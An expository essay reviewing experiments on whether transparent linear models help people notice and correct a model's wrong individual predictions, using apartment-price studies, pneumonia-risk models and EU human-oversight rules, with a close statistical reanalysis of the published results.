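# Transparent models and people's ability to notice wrong individual predictions

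## Readable models and the hope that people will catch their errors

A transparent model is a predictive model whose workings its users can see, for instance because the screen lists the weight the model gives to each input. Doctors, lenders, judges and employers now consult predictive models, but typically a person still decides whether to follow each prediction. Since any model is sometimes wrong, that person needs to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested the natural assumption that seeing how a model works helps people do this. In four experiments, 3,800 people priced New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. In some of the experiments, people who saw the model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who did not.

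### A price formula and its parts

The simplest model in those experiments fits on one line:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This is a linear model. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds the results to a constant. With inputs x₁ to xₚ, the prediction is b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ, where b₀ is the constant and the other b's are the coefficients. An apartment with two bathrooms and 1,200 square feet comes to $700,000 + $1,200,000 − $260,000, or $1,640,000. One more bathroom adds $350,000 whether the apartment is large or tiny, because a coefficient does not change with the other inputs. Fixed coefficients make the formula easy to read, but they also cause errors when the value of another bathroom depends on the apartment's size.

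A sparse model uses only a few inputs. The formula above uses two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also built a version with eight, adding bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and to a school. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that sparse models are preferable where they work, partly because people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. Two coefficients are well within that limit and eight are close to it.

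A black box is a model whose user sees the inputs and the prediction but not how one leads to the other. Rudin points out that the function may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as with most deep neural networks, or a company may keep it secret. She considers COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could read it if the owner published it. The black-box model in the apartment experiments was likewise only hidden. It used the same linear formula as the transparent model, but people couldn't see the coefficients, so any difference in their behavior had to come from what they saw.

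The models discussed so far are readable because their makers built them that way. Another approach is to keep a complicated model and add an explanation afterwards. Suppose a neural network prices apartments. A second program could run the network on many apartments similar to the one for sale, fit a simple formula to the results, and report that a bathroom is worth about $350,000 in such apartments. The linear model uses that number to calculate the price, but in the explanation it summarizes how the network's outputs vary among similar apartments, and the network itself may contain no such number.

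Rudin objects that explanations added to a model cannot be completely faithful to it. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. So it must differ somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 percent. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different variables. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American arrest data that Rudin has worked with, so an explanation program could produce a rule that uses race to reproduce the predictions of a model that never does. Rudin observes that someone looking for mistakes then has two models to troubleshoot. A strange explanation might mean that the prediction is bad or only that the explanation is. A transparent linear model removes that doubt, so it makes a good test case, because if people fail to catch its errors,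 unfaithful explanations cannot be the cause.

### Predicting the model, following it and departing from it

Someone who can read the price formula might work out its predictions in advance, follow them when they are good, and depart from them when they are bad. People can easily conflate these three things by calling them all "understanding".

The ability to predict a model's output is usually called simulatability, a name Lipton gave it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). In his strict sense, a model is transparent if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls a model simulatable if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured simulatability by asking people to guess a model's prediction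 and calculating the simulation error, which is the distance between the guess and the actual prediction.

It is important for people to follow models because models are often more accurate than their users, who tend to resist using them. But people also need to depart from a model's predictions at times, because no model is accurate everywhere. The measure here is deviation, the distance between the model's prediction and the person's final estimate.

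The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. A reader can simulate the model perfectly by calculating $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. That price is almost certainly far too high, because three bathrooms in so small an apartment are not worth three times as much as one. To correct it, the reader has to notice the odd combination, work out roughly how much to take off, and trust that judgment over the computer's. Being able to do the sum is not enough for any of these steps, while a broker who had never seen the formula might object to the price immediately.

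People who follow a model when it is right will not necessarily depart from it when it is wrong. Staying close to its prediction helps them in the first case and hurts them in the second. If a display simply made people more confident in the model, they would do better on ordinary apartments and worse on the one with three bathrooms. To improve their estimates for both, transparency has to help people tell when the model is right and when it is wrong.

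European law relies on people being able to catch a model's errors. *Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight (European Commission, text of July 2026), requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override it. The rule does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists error detection among the ways human oversight can reduce harm, and warns that overseers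 can miss inaccurate outputs.

### Why one might expect transparency to help

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment one should not explain black boxes at all but replace them with readable models. She thinks the price in accuracy is usually small. Where the data consist of meaningful, structured inputs, she finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Her example is a list of three rules that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is

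- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- of any age with more than three prior offenses.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar error rates, though COMPAS takes more than 130 factors.

Part of Rudin's case applies directly to individual decisions. COMPAS scores do not include how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh the score and the seriousness together themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. She argues that with a transparent model, a judge could see that the seriousness of the crime is missing and adjust for it. Decision researchers call this general situation the broken-leg problem. A model may forecast very well how often people go to the movies in a given week, but we should still ignore its forecast for a man we know has his leg in a full cast. The three-bathroom apartment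 is somewhat similar when the model uses two inputs, since the buyer can see that the apartment has only one bedroom and that the formula does not include bedrooms.

This seems right, because a reader who can see every input can find out what is missing, which the user of a black box cannot do. But Rudin's claim is about what a judge could see. The example doesn't show whether judges would look on a busy day, with a number already in front of them.

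She also worries about typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and a form has 130 of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73 percent. A form with three entries would contain a mistake about 3 percent of the time. This is a good argument for sparse models, but they help by reducing the number of errors, not by helping people notice the ones that remain. A three-entry model would have the same benefit if its rules were hidden.

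Simulatability could help people catch errors more directly. Someone who retraces the calculation for the three-bathroom apartment will find that $1,050,000 of the price comes from bathrooms, which is where the prediction goes wrong. A black-box user sees only a total of about $1.5 million and has to guess what went into it. If people catch errors by retracing steps, they should do much better with the transparent model.

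Lipton argues that linear models are not inherently readable, because nobody can hold one in mind if it has enough inputs. A compact neural network may then be more transparent. He also warns against taking coefficients at face value. The association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A person who reads such a coefficient as a fact about vaccines could replace a good prediction with a worse one. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to state which sense they mean, and being able to step through a calculation is one of several.

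### Why understanding might breed acceptance

Transparency might just as plausibly raise people's trust in all of a model's predictions, including the wrong ones. Lipton remarks that a person might feel more at ease with a well-understood model even if the understanding served no obvious purpose.

Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered directional predictions for two of the three abilities. They expected people to simulate a transparent two-input model better than a black box with eight inputs, and to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. For noticing mistakes on unusual apartments, they predicted only that the groups would differ. They reasoned that someone who understands the model better may be better equipped to see that a prediction is too high, but may also follow the model more closely. Their hunch at the time was that transparency would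 help people notice mistakes.

A reader might accept a wrong prediction because she checks the arithmetic, finds it correct, and feels that she has checked the price. Adding $350,000 for a bathroom does not look absurd in Manhattan. Each part of the formula seems reasonable by itself, even though the formula doesn't suit this apartment. This explanation is speculative, and so is the rival one, that readers catch errors by retracing the model's steps. Only observing readers can show whether they use the visible workings to question a prediction or to reassure themselves about it.

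### A wrong pattern in the model and a wrong prediction in use

People who expect transparency to help can point to a success. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is similar to a linear model but outputs probabilities. But another method in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

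The pattern did exist in the data. Patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned, so the project set them aside and used logistic regression, where changing a single weight fixed the problem.

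Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, which replaces each fixed coefficient with a curve and sums the curves, so that one can plot the effect of every input. Their model also included terms for some pairs of inputs. On data from 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each, it did slightly better than the less readable methods they tried (0.857 against 0.846 for random forests, for example). The plots showed the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier project had not recognized these two, and the researchers suspected that they had the same cause as the asthma effect.

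This is good evidence that readable models let experts find dangerous patterns, but much weaker evidence that users will notice a wrong prediction, because the two tasks have little in common. The pneumonia researchers examined the whole model before anyone used it. They checked whether each term made medical sense, and one discovery protected every later patient with asthma. The user of a finished model has to judge one prediction for one case. Often there is also nothing in the model to repair. The bathroom coefficient works well enough for ordinary apartments, and the whole formula accounts for 82 percent of the variance in selling prices. Setting the coefficient to zero to fix the prediction for one unusual apartment would worsen the predictions for all the others. The error appears only when the coefficient is applied to an unusual case, so someone who had approved every term beforehand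 would still have to catch the mistake when it occurred.

Caruana and colleagues also claim that people can fully understand their second model's predictions patient by patient. The model predicts the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, far too many for anyone to survey, so they sorted the terms by how much each added to a given patient's risk and looked at the top six. For one patient, with a predicted risk of 93 percent, the list began with 40 inpatient visits in all and 19 in the past year. They base their claim on their own reading of three predictions, none of which they present as mistaken. They did not give doctors a mixture of sound and faulty predictions to see which ones the doctors would reject. A list of the largest contributions is also poorly suited to Rudin's judge, who needs to see what the model leaves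 out.

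## Predicting and following the model in the apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied people who had no part in building the model they used. For the first experiment, they recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. All were in the United States and had approval ratings above 97 percent. The participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Each received a flat $2.50, so nobody earned more by being accurate.

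### Five groups and one set of apartments

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups, four of which had a model's help. CLEAR-2 (248 people) saw the coefficients of a two-input model, and CLEAR-8 (247) saw those of an eight-input model. BB-2 (247) and BB-8 (256) had the same two models as black boxes, with their coefficients hidden. In all four groups, arrows on the screen ran from the inputs the model used into a box labeled "model," so even the black-box groups knew which inputs the model used but not how much weight it gave each one. The remaining 252 people priced the apartments without a model.

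In this 2 × 2 design, researchers can estimate the effect of visible coefficients by comparing the two CLEAR groups with the two BB groups, and the effect of the extra inputs by comparing the two-input groups with the eight-input groups.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, however many of them the model used, and the four groups with a model also saw the same predictions. The researchers fitted the two-input formula to 2013 to 2015 sales data from the real-estate website StreetEasy and rounded the coefficients to make them readable. For the eight-input version, they kept the constant and the coefficients for bathrooms and square feet, and fitted only the other six. They then rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and picked ordinary apartments for which the two versions agreed. Any difference in behavior between the CLEAR-2 and BB-8 groups therefore could not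 be due to one group getting better advice.

Participants first read instructions, which explained the formula in plain English for the CLEAR groups. Before continuing, they had to answer a question about how many inputs their model used. They then completed a training phase with ten apartments in random order. For each apartment, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate, and learned the actual selling price.

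These ten apartments were representative of how often the model went wrong. The researchers had drawn 5,000 random sets of ten apartments, worked out the typical spread of errors within a set, and chosen apartments to match it. In training, every participant saw the model price one apartment $500,000 too low and another about $250,000 too high. The ordinary apartments in the test had a similar spread of errors.

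In the test phase, people saw twelve new apartments and did not learn the selling prices as they went along. For each apartment, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, using a slider from zero to $3 million, and rated their confidence in the guess. They then saw the model's prediction and rated their confidence that it was right. Finally, with their guess and the model's prediction still on the screen, they estimated the selling price themselves and rated their confidence in that estimate. People without a model gave only an estimate and a confidence rating. The first ten apartments were ordinary ones in random order, and all the results below concern those ten. The last two had too many bathrooms for their size, and the researchers used them to test whether people corrected the model.

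Few Americans know Manhattan prices well, and people who don't know what an apartment should cost might rely more on a model. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 750 new people, about 150 in each of the same five groups, and divided all prices and maintenance fees by ten to bring them close to typical American levels. The two-input formula became $35,000 per bathroom plus $100 per square foot minus $26,000. The only other change was to the description of the neighborhood.

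### Three distances for one apartment

One of the ordinary test apartments had one bedroom, one bathroom and 925 square feet. It had three rooms in all, had spent 80 days on the market, carried a maintenance fee of $954, and was less than a fifth of a mile from the subway and about a third of a mile from a school. The two-input formula gives

$350,000 × 1 + $1,000 × 925 − $260,000 = $1,015,000.

The eight-input formula gives $957,560. Both round to $1.0 million, which is what all four groups saw. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

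Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million, sees that it predicts $1.0 million, and settles on $950,000 as her own estimate. Write m for the model's prediction, uₘ for her guess at it, uₐ for her own estimate and a for the actual price. The experiments measured three distances, all without regard to sign:

- simulation error = |m − uₘ| = $200,000
- deviation = |m − uₐ| = $50,000
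- prediction error = |a − uₐ| = $25,000

She was right to depart from the model, since copying it would have left her $75,000 off. If she had moved $50,000 upward instead, her deviation would have been the same, but her prediction error would have been $125,000. Deviation measures only how closely a person follows the model, so judging whether following it was wise also requires the selling price.

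The average distances on the ten ordinary apartments were as follows.

| Group | Simulation error, Exp. 1 | Deviation, Exp. 1 | Prediction error, Exp. 1 | Simulation error, Exp. 2 | Deviation, Exp. 2 | Prediction error, Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 | $22,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $26,000 | $16,000 | $26,000 |
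| BB-2 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | $23,000 |
| BB-8 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $22,000 | $14,000 | $23,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – | – | $31,000 |

### Guessing what the model will predict

The CLEAR-2 group predicted the model best, as the researchers had expected. In the first experiment its average simulation error was $132,000, while the other three groups with a model averaged between $206,000 and $261,000. Comparing CLEAR-2 with those three groups gives t(994) = −12.06. A t value is a difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance, and the number in parentheses reflects the sample size. Values beyond about 2 in either direction conventionally count as significant, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second experiment gave almost the same result, with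 t(594) = −10.41.

Still, $132,000 is a large error for people who had the formula in front of them. Someone who worked out every sum exactly would have differed from the displayed predictions only because of rounding, by an average of about $27,000 on these ten apartments. Many people in CLEAR-2 must have estimated by eye or done the arithmetic roughly, perhaps because they earned nothing for exact answers. A model can meet Lipton's standard for transparency, as this two-input formula easily does, without people actually stepping through its calculations.

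People in the CLEAR-8 condition, who saw all eight coefficients, were the worst at predicting the model's output. Their predictions were further off than those of people in BB-8, who saw no coefficients, by $22,000 in the first experiment and $4,000 in the second, where prices were a tenth as high. Judging from the published statistics, this gap is about two standard errors in the first experiment and about three in the second. The gap between CLEAR-8 and BB-2 was wider, at $55,000 in the first experiment. Knowing that the model used only bathrooms and square feet, even without seeing their coefficients, seems to have helped people more than seeing all eight coefficients.

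The length of the calculation is not a complete explanation. Both formulas have the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and square feet. On the ten ordinary apartments, the six other terms together changed the price by at most about $75,000. A person in CLEAR-8 who ignored those six terms would have come as close to the displayed prediction as a person in CLEAR-2 who did the sum exactly. But people were not told on the screen that the other terms would nearly cancel, and someone who added only a few of them could easily end up further off than someone who ignored them all.

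Visible coefficients helped people simulate the model when there were two of them and apparently hurt when there were eight. An overall comparison of transparent and black-box models would have hidden this. The CLEAR groups together averaged about $197,000 and the BB groups about $223,000. This modest overall difference combines a large benefit from transparency with two coefficients and a smaller apparent harm with eight.

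### Following the model on ordinary apartments

Participants in CLEAR-2 did not stay closer to the model than those in BB-8 when estimating the actual price, although the researchers had also predicted they would. The average deviation was $155,000 in CLEAR-2 and $151,000 in BB-8, a difference that chance could easily produce (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two displays had the same effect. In the second experiment, the average deviation was about $14,000 in both groups (p = 0.626).

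In the first experiment, people in CLEAR-2 predicted the model's output with an error more than $100,000 smaller than people in BB-8, but they followed the model no more closely. A person can know what the model will predict and still think the prediction is wrong.

People's reported confidence also did not match how they used the predictions. In the first experiment, the CLEAR-2 group rated its confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher than the BB-8 group did, on a five-point scale (t(994) = 4.27). People gave this rating just after seeing the prediction and just before setting their own price. Yet the CLEAR-2 group's prices were no closer to the model's predictions. Someone who had asked users only about their confidence would have concluded that they trusted the simple transparent model more, and would have misjudged its effect on their decisions.

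However, the difference in confidence was small and may not be real. In the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.303), and the standardized effect fell from 0.23 to 0.07. They had not preregistered a prediction about confidence. The evidence for a mismatch between ratings and behavior therefore comes from only one experiment, whereas participants did not follow the transparent model more closely in either experiment.

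### What people lost by adjusting the prices

People would have predicted prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, people without a model were off by $331,000 on average, and people with one were off by $232,000 to $248,000. The model's predictions, as shown on the screen, were off by about $165,000 on average, calculated from the published list of apartments. Having a model reduced people's errors by about $95,000, and copying its predictions would have reduced them by roughly $70,000 more. In the second experiment, too, people without a model had the largest errors and the model alone had the smallest.

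"Ordinary" here describes the apartment's layout, not how well the model priced it. A three-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 1,530 square feet sold for $2.53 million, but people saw a prediction of $2.0 million. A two-bedroom apartment sold for $999,000, but the prediction was $1.3 million. Raising the first prediction and lowering the second would have made them much more accurate, but the screen gave people little reason to do so.

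The eight facts shown about each apartment were not always enough to predict its price accurately. Two of the apartments in training were 540-square-foot studios with one bathroom and maintenance fees of $332 and $331. They were the same distance as each other from the subway, and likewise from a school. The first had been on the market for 72 days and sold for $455,000, while the second had been on the market for 59 days and sold for $795,000. The model's rounded prediction was $600,000 for both, and probably no one could have done much better with the same facts. The screen didn't show whatever made the second studio so much more expensive, perhaps its view or its condition.

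A little algebra explains why adjustments are costly in this situation. A person's error is the model's error plus the person's own departure from the model:

uₐ − a = (m − a) + (uₐ − m)

If people's departures from the model's predictions are unrelated to the model's errors, they offset those errors about as often as they add to them. The average squared error still rises, because the average squared departure is added to the model's own average squared error. Departures reduce the average squared error only if they tend to be toward the actual price.

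A rough calculation suggests that people had very little idea which of the model's predictions were too high and which too low, and would have lost nothing by leaving them alone. If people's departures from the model were random, bell-shaped noise with an average size of $150,000, about the deviation the researchers measured, adding them to the model's actual errors on the ten apartments would produce an average error of about $230,000. Three of the four groups with a model had average errors between $232,000 and $234,000. The calculation is crude, since people probably moved further from the model on expensive apartments than on cheap ones.

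The researchers call following the model beneficial in this sense. The benefit is an average over a set of apartments, and people had some reason to know about it because they had just seen ten of the model's predictions next to the selling prices. They had also seen the model miss by half a million dollars. Earlier research on forecasting has found that people lose trust in a model after they see it make mistakes, even if they would have made larger ones, and something similar may have happened in all four groups. It cannot explain differences among the groups, because they had all seen the same mistakes.

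### The group that saw the most

In both experiments, the CLEAR-8 group was the worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from it and made the least accurate estimates. Its simulation errors (t(994) = 7.96 and t(594) = 7.23), deviations (p = 0.018 and p = 0.012) and prediction errors (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001) were significantly larger than those of the other three groups with a model.

These comparisons deserve some caution because the researchers ran them after seeing in the graphs that CLEAR-8 stood out. Testing whichever of four groups looks worst makes a chance result more likely to appear significant. Multiplying each p-value by four is a simple correction. The simulation and prediction-error results remain clearly significant after it, but the p-values for deviation rise to about 0.07 and 0.05. The same group came last on the same three measures in two separate samples, which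 supports the pattern, although the measures are not independent. When people's adjustments are close to noise, a group that adjusts more will also make larger errors.

The effects on simulation and prediction error also differ greatly in size. Simulation error was $129,000 higher with CLEAR-8 than with CLEAR-2. The gap in prediction error between the best and worst groups was only $16,000, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note is about 1 percent of the average selling price. In the second experiment it was $4,000, or about 3 percent. A seller would barely notice an extra error of that size. By comparison, having no model increased people's prediction error by around $95,000, so the choice of display affected accuracy far less than whether people had a model.

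The researchers think that CLEAR-8's screen contained too much information. Another possible explanation they mention is that one of the eight coefficients looked wrong. The model lowered its predicted price for each additional room. This is statistically reasonable because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which have their own coefficients. But a person who reads that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper may well conclude that the model is bad and trust it less. Lipton described this danger using the example of vaccination and flu. Here it would have led people to abandon predictions that were better than their own.

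If the amount of information is the problem, any eight-coefficient display should cause trouble, even if every number looks sensible. If the negative coefficient is the problem, a designer could keep all eight numbers and explain that one, or fit the model in a way that avoids it. The first two experiments do not show which explanation is right, because everyone in CLEAR-8 saw both the long list and the odd coefficient.

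### How much the missing difference proves

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the study had a good chance of finding one, and statistical power is that chance for a difference of a given size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a small pilot study to choose a sample size that would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation between CLEAR-2 and BB-8. That difference is a third of the average deviation. With the planned power, the researchers would probably have missed the effect if a transparent model had brought people $20,000 closer to its predictions.

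The data were more precise than the plan required. The two groups differed by about $4,000 with a t value of 0.67, which implies a standard error of $6,000 or $7,000. With a 95 percent confidence interval, the CLEAR-2 group's predictions could be anywhere from about $10,000 closer to the model's than the BB-8 group's to about $18,000 further away. A large gain in following is therefore very unlikely, since even a $10,000 gain would be only about 7 percent of the average deviation. For the second experiment, the researchers again chose a sample size that would give them at least 80 percent power.

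A bigger problem is that the researchers compared CLEAR-2 with BB-8, two groups that differ both in whether the coefficients are visible and in the number of inputs. They expected transparency and simplicity each to draw people toward the model, which would have made the gap largest between the group with both and the group with neither. But opposing effects can cancel in such a comparison, and this seems to have happened in the first experiment.

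Averaged across the number of inputs, deviation from the model was about $160,000 in the CLEAR groups and $148,000 in the BB groups, so people who saw the coefficients followed the model less closely, by about $12,000. Averaged across coefficient visibility, people with an eight-input model deviated about $8,000 more than people with a two-input model, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Compared with BB-8, CLEAR-2 had visible coefficients, which went with more deviation, and fewer inputs, which went with less. The two differences largely offset each other, leaving the $4,000 gap that the researchers tested.

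In the researchers' analysis of variance, transparency had a significant effect on deviation in the first experiment (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). F is the ratio of the variation between group averages to the variation among people in the same group. Deviation was $11,000 higher with visible coefficients when the model had two inputs and $13,000 higher when it had eight, so the effect did not come from CLEAR-8 alone. The difference between those two increases was not significant (p = 0.81).

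The published text nevertheless states that the four groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model. Since the groups were nearly equal in size, one can combine the entries in the table into a single test of all four. This gives an F of about 2.7, and the threshold for significance is 2.6, so the statement is doubtful at best. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have released the data and code for all their tests, so readers can compute the exact figure.

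The $12,000 difference is small, about 8 percent of the average deviation and 1 percent of the average selling price, and the researchers had not predicted it. In the second experiment the difference was in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.069). In a third, where people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, it was in the opposite direction. The safest reading of the first two experiments is that transparency did not make people follow good predictions more closely and may have made them follow those predictions slightly less. "No effect on adherence" is too strong a summary, because failing to find the expected benefit does not prove that there was no effect.

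If the CLEAR groups stay too close to the model when it badly overprices an apartment, a general increase in trust is unlikely to be the reason. If visible coefficients raised people's trust in every prediction, these groups should also have stayed closer to the model on ordinary apartments, and in these two experiments they did not.

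## Correcting the model on two overpriced apartments

The last two apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' test, apartments 11 and 12, had too many bathrooms for their size. The model priced both far too high, so a person could do better than the model only by predicting a much lower price.

### Working out the two prices

Apartment 11 is a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input formula gives

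$350,000 × 2 + $1,000 × 750 − $260,000 = $1,190,000.

The apartment sold for $649,000. The two-input model's prediction is $541,000 too high. The eight-input model predicts $1,099,550, which is about $450,000 too high. People saw their model's prediction rounded, to $1.2 million for the two-input model and $1.1 million for the eight-input model.

Apartment 12 has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it at $1,516,000 and the eight-input version at $1,475,960. Both round to $1.5 million, the price all four groups saw. The researchers invented this apartment because their data contained none on which both versions made the same large mistake. It therefore has no selling price, so the model's exact error can't be known. With one bathroom instead of three, the two-input formula would give $816,000. If the two extra bathrooms add nothing to the value of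 such a small home, its prediction is $700,000 too high.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that the formula leaves out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The two-input version doesn't use the number of bedrooms. The eight-input version adds a separate amount for bedrooms, so the value it assigns to a bathroom can't depend on how many bedrooms there are.

Two apartments in the experiments each had two bedrooms and 1,240 square feet. The one with one bathroom sold for $999,000, and the one with two bathrooms sold for $1.7 million. Two others each had one bedroom and 750 square feet. The one with one bathroom sold for $849,000, while apartment 11, with two bathrooms, sold for $200,000 less. The formula adds $350,000 for the second bathroom in both pairs. The apartments also differed in other ways, so they prove little about the New York market, but they show that a fixed amount per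 bathroom can be far too low or far too high.

The extra bathroom explains only part of the error on apartment 11. A participant who spotted the problem and took off exactly the $350,000 that the formula adds for the bathroom would still have guessed $840,000, which is $191,000 above the selling price. The apartment had been on the market for 225 days, longer than any other in the experiments, so buyers may have seen a drawback that isn't among the eight listed facts.

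Attentive participants had a fair chance of noticing that something was odd. They had seen 20 apartments, none of which had three bathrooms, and only the studios had more bathrooms than bedrooms. They had also learned in training that the 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom sold for $849,000.

### How the groups priced them

The researchers had registered no direction for this comparison before the first experiment. Before the second, they registered the surprising prediction that people with a transparent model would correct it less, and that this effect would be stronger for apartment 12, the odder of the two.

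The table compares the two groups that saw coefficients with the two that did not.

| Transparent compared with black-box groups | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment 12, deviation from the model | smaller, F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003 | smaller, t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001 |
| Apartment 11, deviation from the model | no significant difference, p = 0.24 | no significant difference, p = 0.069 |
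| Apartment 11, prediction error | larger, F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001 | larger, F(1, 594) = 7.16, p = 0.008 |

The model's price for apartment 12 was far too high, and people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to it. The CLEAR-2 group, which could simulate the model best, stayed closest. The group's average estimate was $1.48 million in the first experiment and $146,000 in the second, where the model predicted $150,000.

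Showing people the model's coefficients did not significantly affect deviation on apartment 11. Deviation did differ significantly across all four groups in the second experiment (F(3, 594) = 3.00, p = 0.03), but the two-input groups had seen a prediction of $120,000 and the eight-input groups one of $110,000. Most of the difference was associated with the number of inputs. In both experiments, however, the transparent groups' final prices were further from the apartment's actual sale price.

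People without a model did better on apartment 11 than people who had one (t(1245) = −7.99 in the first experiment and t(745) = −6.41 in the second), although having a model considerably reduced errors on ordinary apartments. People with a model improved on its price for apartment 11, but not enough. On apartment 12, they also named higher prices than people without a model. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it.

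Most of the increase in people's error on apartment 11 came from seeing the model's wrong price, and seeing its coefficients added to it. Based on calculations from the published tests, having a model increased the error by about 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, and visible coefficients increased it by about another 0.36 and 0.22. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average.

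### Why both results for apartment 11 can hold

On apartment 11, the transparent groups were no closer to the model but were further from the selling price. These results would contradict each other if everyone had answered between the selling price and the model's prediction. Suppose someone in a two-input group sees the model predict $1.2 million and answers $1.1 million. Her deviation from the model is $100,000 and her prediction error is $451,000. If she moves $50,000 closer to the model, her error grows by $50,000. Within this range, a group with larger errors must have smaller deviations by the same amount, so a test of one should give the same result as a test of the other.

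In the first experiment, the effect of visible coefficients had an F value of 1.38 for deviation and 31.98 for prediction error. These results differ so much that many people must have answered outside the range between the actual price and the model's prediction. Answers of $1.1 million and $1.3 million both deviate from the model's prediction by $100,000, because deviation ignores direction, but their errors are $451,000 and $651,000.

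The most likely explanation is that the transparent groups gave more answers above the model's price and fewer below it, at about the same average distance from it. Readers can check this in the data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues released.

The researchers conclude from the deviations that the groups in the first experiment corrected the model about equally well on apartment 11, but their data on prediction error are evidence against this. When the selling price is known, a prediction's distance from it is the better measure, because it shows whether the person's adjustment helped. The researchers had registered a plan to analyze prediction errors but no expectation about which group would do worse, and they label the analysis post hoc. A second sample gave the same result, which makes a chance finding less likely.

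### The size of the gap on apartment 12

A significant test shows that a difference is probably real, not that it is large. With two halves of roughly equal size, one can estimate the difference in standard deviations as 2t/√N, where N is the number of people and t is the square root of F. For apartment 12 in the first experiment this gives

2 × 2.97 / √998 ≈ 0.19.

The variance tables in an earlier manuscript by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about $196,000 within groups. The gap in deviation was therefore about $37,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $12,000 to $61,000. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 0.34 standard deviations, or about $6,700, equivalent to $67,000 at New York prices. The researchers do not report any of these sizes, which are calculated from the published tests.

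A gap of $37,000 is 2.5 percent of a $1.5 million prediction and, if the model was $700,000 too high, about 5 percent of the error. The gap in the second experiment was larger, at 4.5 percent of the prediction and almost 10 percent of the error. People in both conditions seem to have left most of the error uncorrected, judging by the CLEAR-2 average and the higher prices given by everyone who had a model, so the gaps don't mean that black-box users caught the error while users of the transparent model missed it.

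These averages could reflect a few large corrections. If people either missed the problem completely or noticed it and took off the full $700,000, a $37,000 gap would mean that about 5 more people in every 100 noticed it with a black box than with a transparent model. In the second experiment, the difference would be about 10 in 100. If those who noticed took off only half as much, both figures would double. Missing 5 or 10 more errors per 100 unusual cases might matter a good deal to a lender who prices thousands of homes, even though the average price barely changes.

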